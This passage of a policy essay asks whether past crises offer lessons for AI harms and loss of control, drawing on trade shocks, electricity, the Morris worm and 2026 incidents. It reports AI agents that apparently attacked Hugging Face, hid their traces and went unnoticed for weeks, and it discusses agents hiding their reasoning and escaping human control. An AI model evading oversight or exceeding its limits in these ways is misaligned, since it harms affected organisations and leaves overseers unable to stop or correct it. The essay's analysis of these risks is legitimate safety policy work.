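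Trade offers a better comparison. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that American areas most exposed to Chinese imports still had lower employment and incomes in 2019, almost a decade after the surge in imports levelled off. Workers did not simply move to growing industries elsewhere. Support for displaced workers may therefore have to last much longer than crisis programmes usually do, and focus on particular places. The places AI affects could differ from those that lost factories, so governments would need local employment data before deciding where to spend.

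### Whether AI breaks with the past

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change society about as gradually as electricity did. They distinguish three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adoption, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. A better model can appear suddenly, but a hospital still has to test it, train its staff and accept legal responsibility. Electric power took almost 40 years to produce clear gains in productivity, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. If adoption stays slow, institutions have time to adapt, and governments can rely mainly on resilience, meaning defences and safety nets that work against many kinds of harm.

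Some writers argue that losing control of a highly capable AI would have no useful precedent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity would not get a second try. After a bank run or a pandemic, survivors can hold an inquiry and prepare better. If an AI far more capable than people escaped human control and defeated every attempt to stop it, nobody would be able to apply the lessons. Many safety researchers also expect the risk to grow as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

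The economic evidence of 2026 favours Narayanan and Kapoor, since AI has not yet cut any country's employment as a recession does. The cyber evidence favours them much less. In September, they conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology) that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cyber security.

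Slow adoption limits harms that depend on organisations choosing to use AI, but an AI-enabled attack can reach a hospital that has not adopted AI. The hospital's defences depend on somebody testing and installing each patch, so slow institutions can make the danger worse in cyber security. Narayanan and Kapoor's original argument did not account for this. They now accept that AI might soon give attackers the advantage and that the risk calls for urgent action.

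Narayanan and Kapoor see the summer's incidents as evidence of continuity, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This inference is weaker than it looks, because people can count only the incidents they have discovered, which leaves out any agents that hid well. Even clumsy agents went unnoticed for weeks or months. The public was angry at the companies, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but they admit that this anger may not change how the companies behave.

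The Morris worm is a close historical parallel, but it is a better guide to building institutions than to predicting what an AI agent will do. On 2 November 1988, a Cornell student named Robert Morris released a worm that was meant to measure the size of the internet. It spread much faster than he intended and infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* argues that this accident helped institutions prepare for later, deliberate attacks, and that the Hugging Face incident could do the same. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, recounts that the worm led to a permanent computer emergency response team. But he also stresses that Morris's program, unlike today's agents, could not search the world's knowledge of security flaws and combine what it found.

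The claim that loss of control has no precedent overstates what has happened in the incidents so far. Narayanan and Kapoor say that known controls would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and the published accounts of exposed credentials and poorly isolated test machines support this. As far as developers have disclosed, they could still stop their agents once they knew what was happening.

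The stronger version of the claim is about systems that do not exist yet, so the mild harm of 2026 cannot refute it. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues does not show that loss of control is a separate category to which no past lesson applies. They found that existing institutions were poorly suited to their loss-of-control scenarios, which seems to support the pessimists, but most of the scenarios in their library imply rapid AI progress, and their ratings varied about as much within a class of threat as between classes.

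While people can still shut an AI system down, practised shutdowns, good records and fast reporting should limit the damage, as they have in other crises. Most of the lessons from 2008, WannaCry and COVID-19 lose their value once people can no longer do so, because those lessons concern how to recover. Resilience is then a poor substitute for preventing the loss of control, so developers would have to show that their controls work before they run the system.
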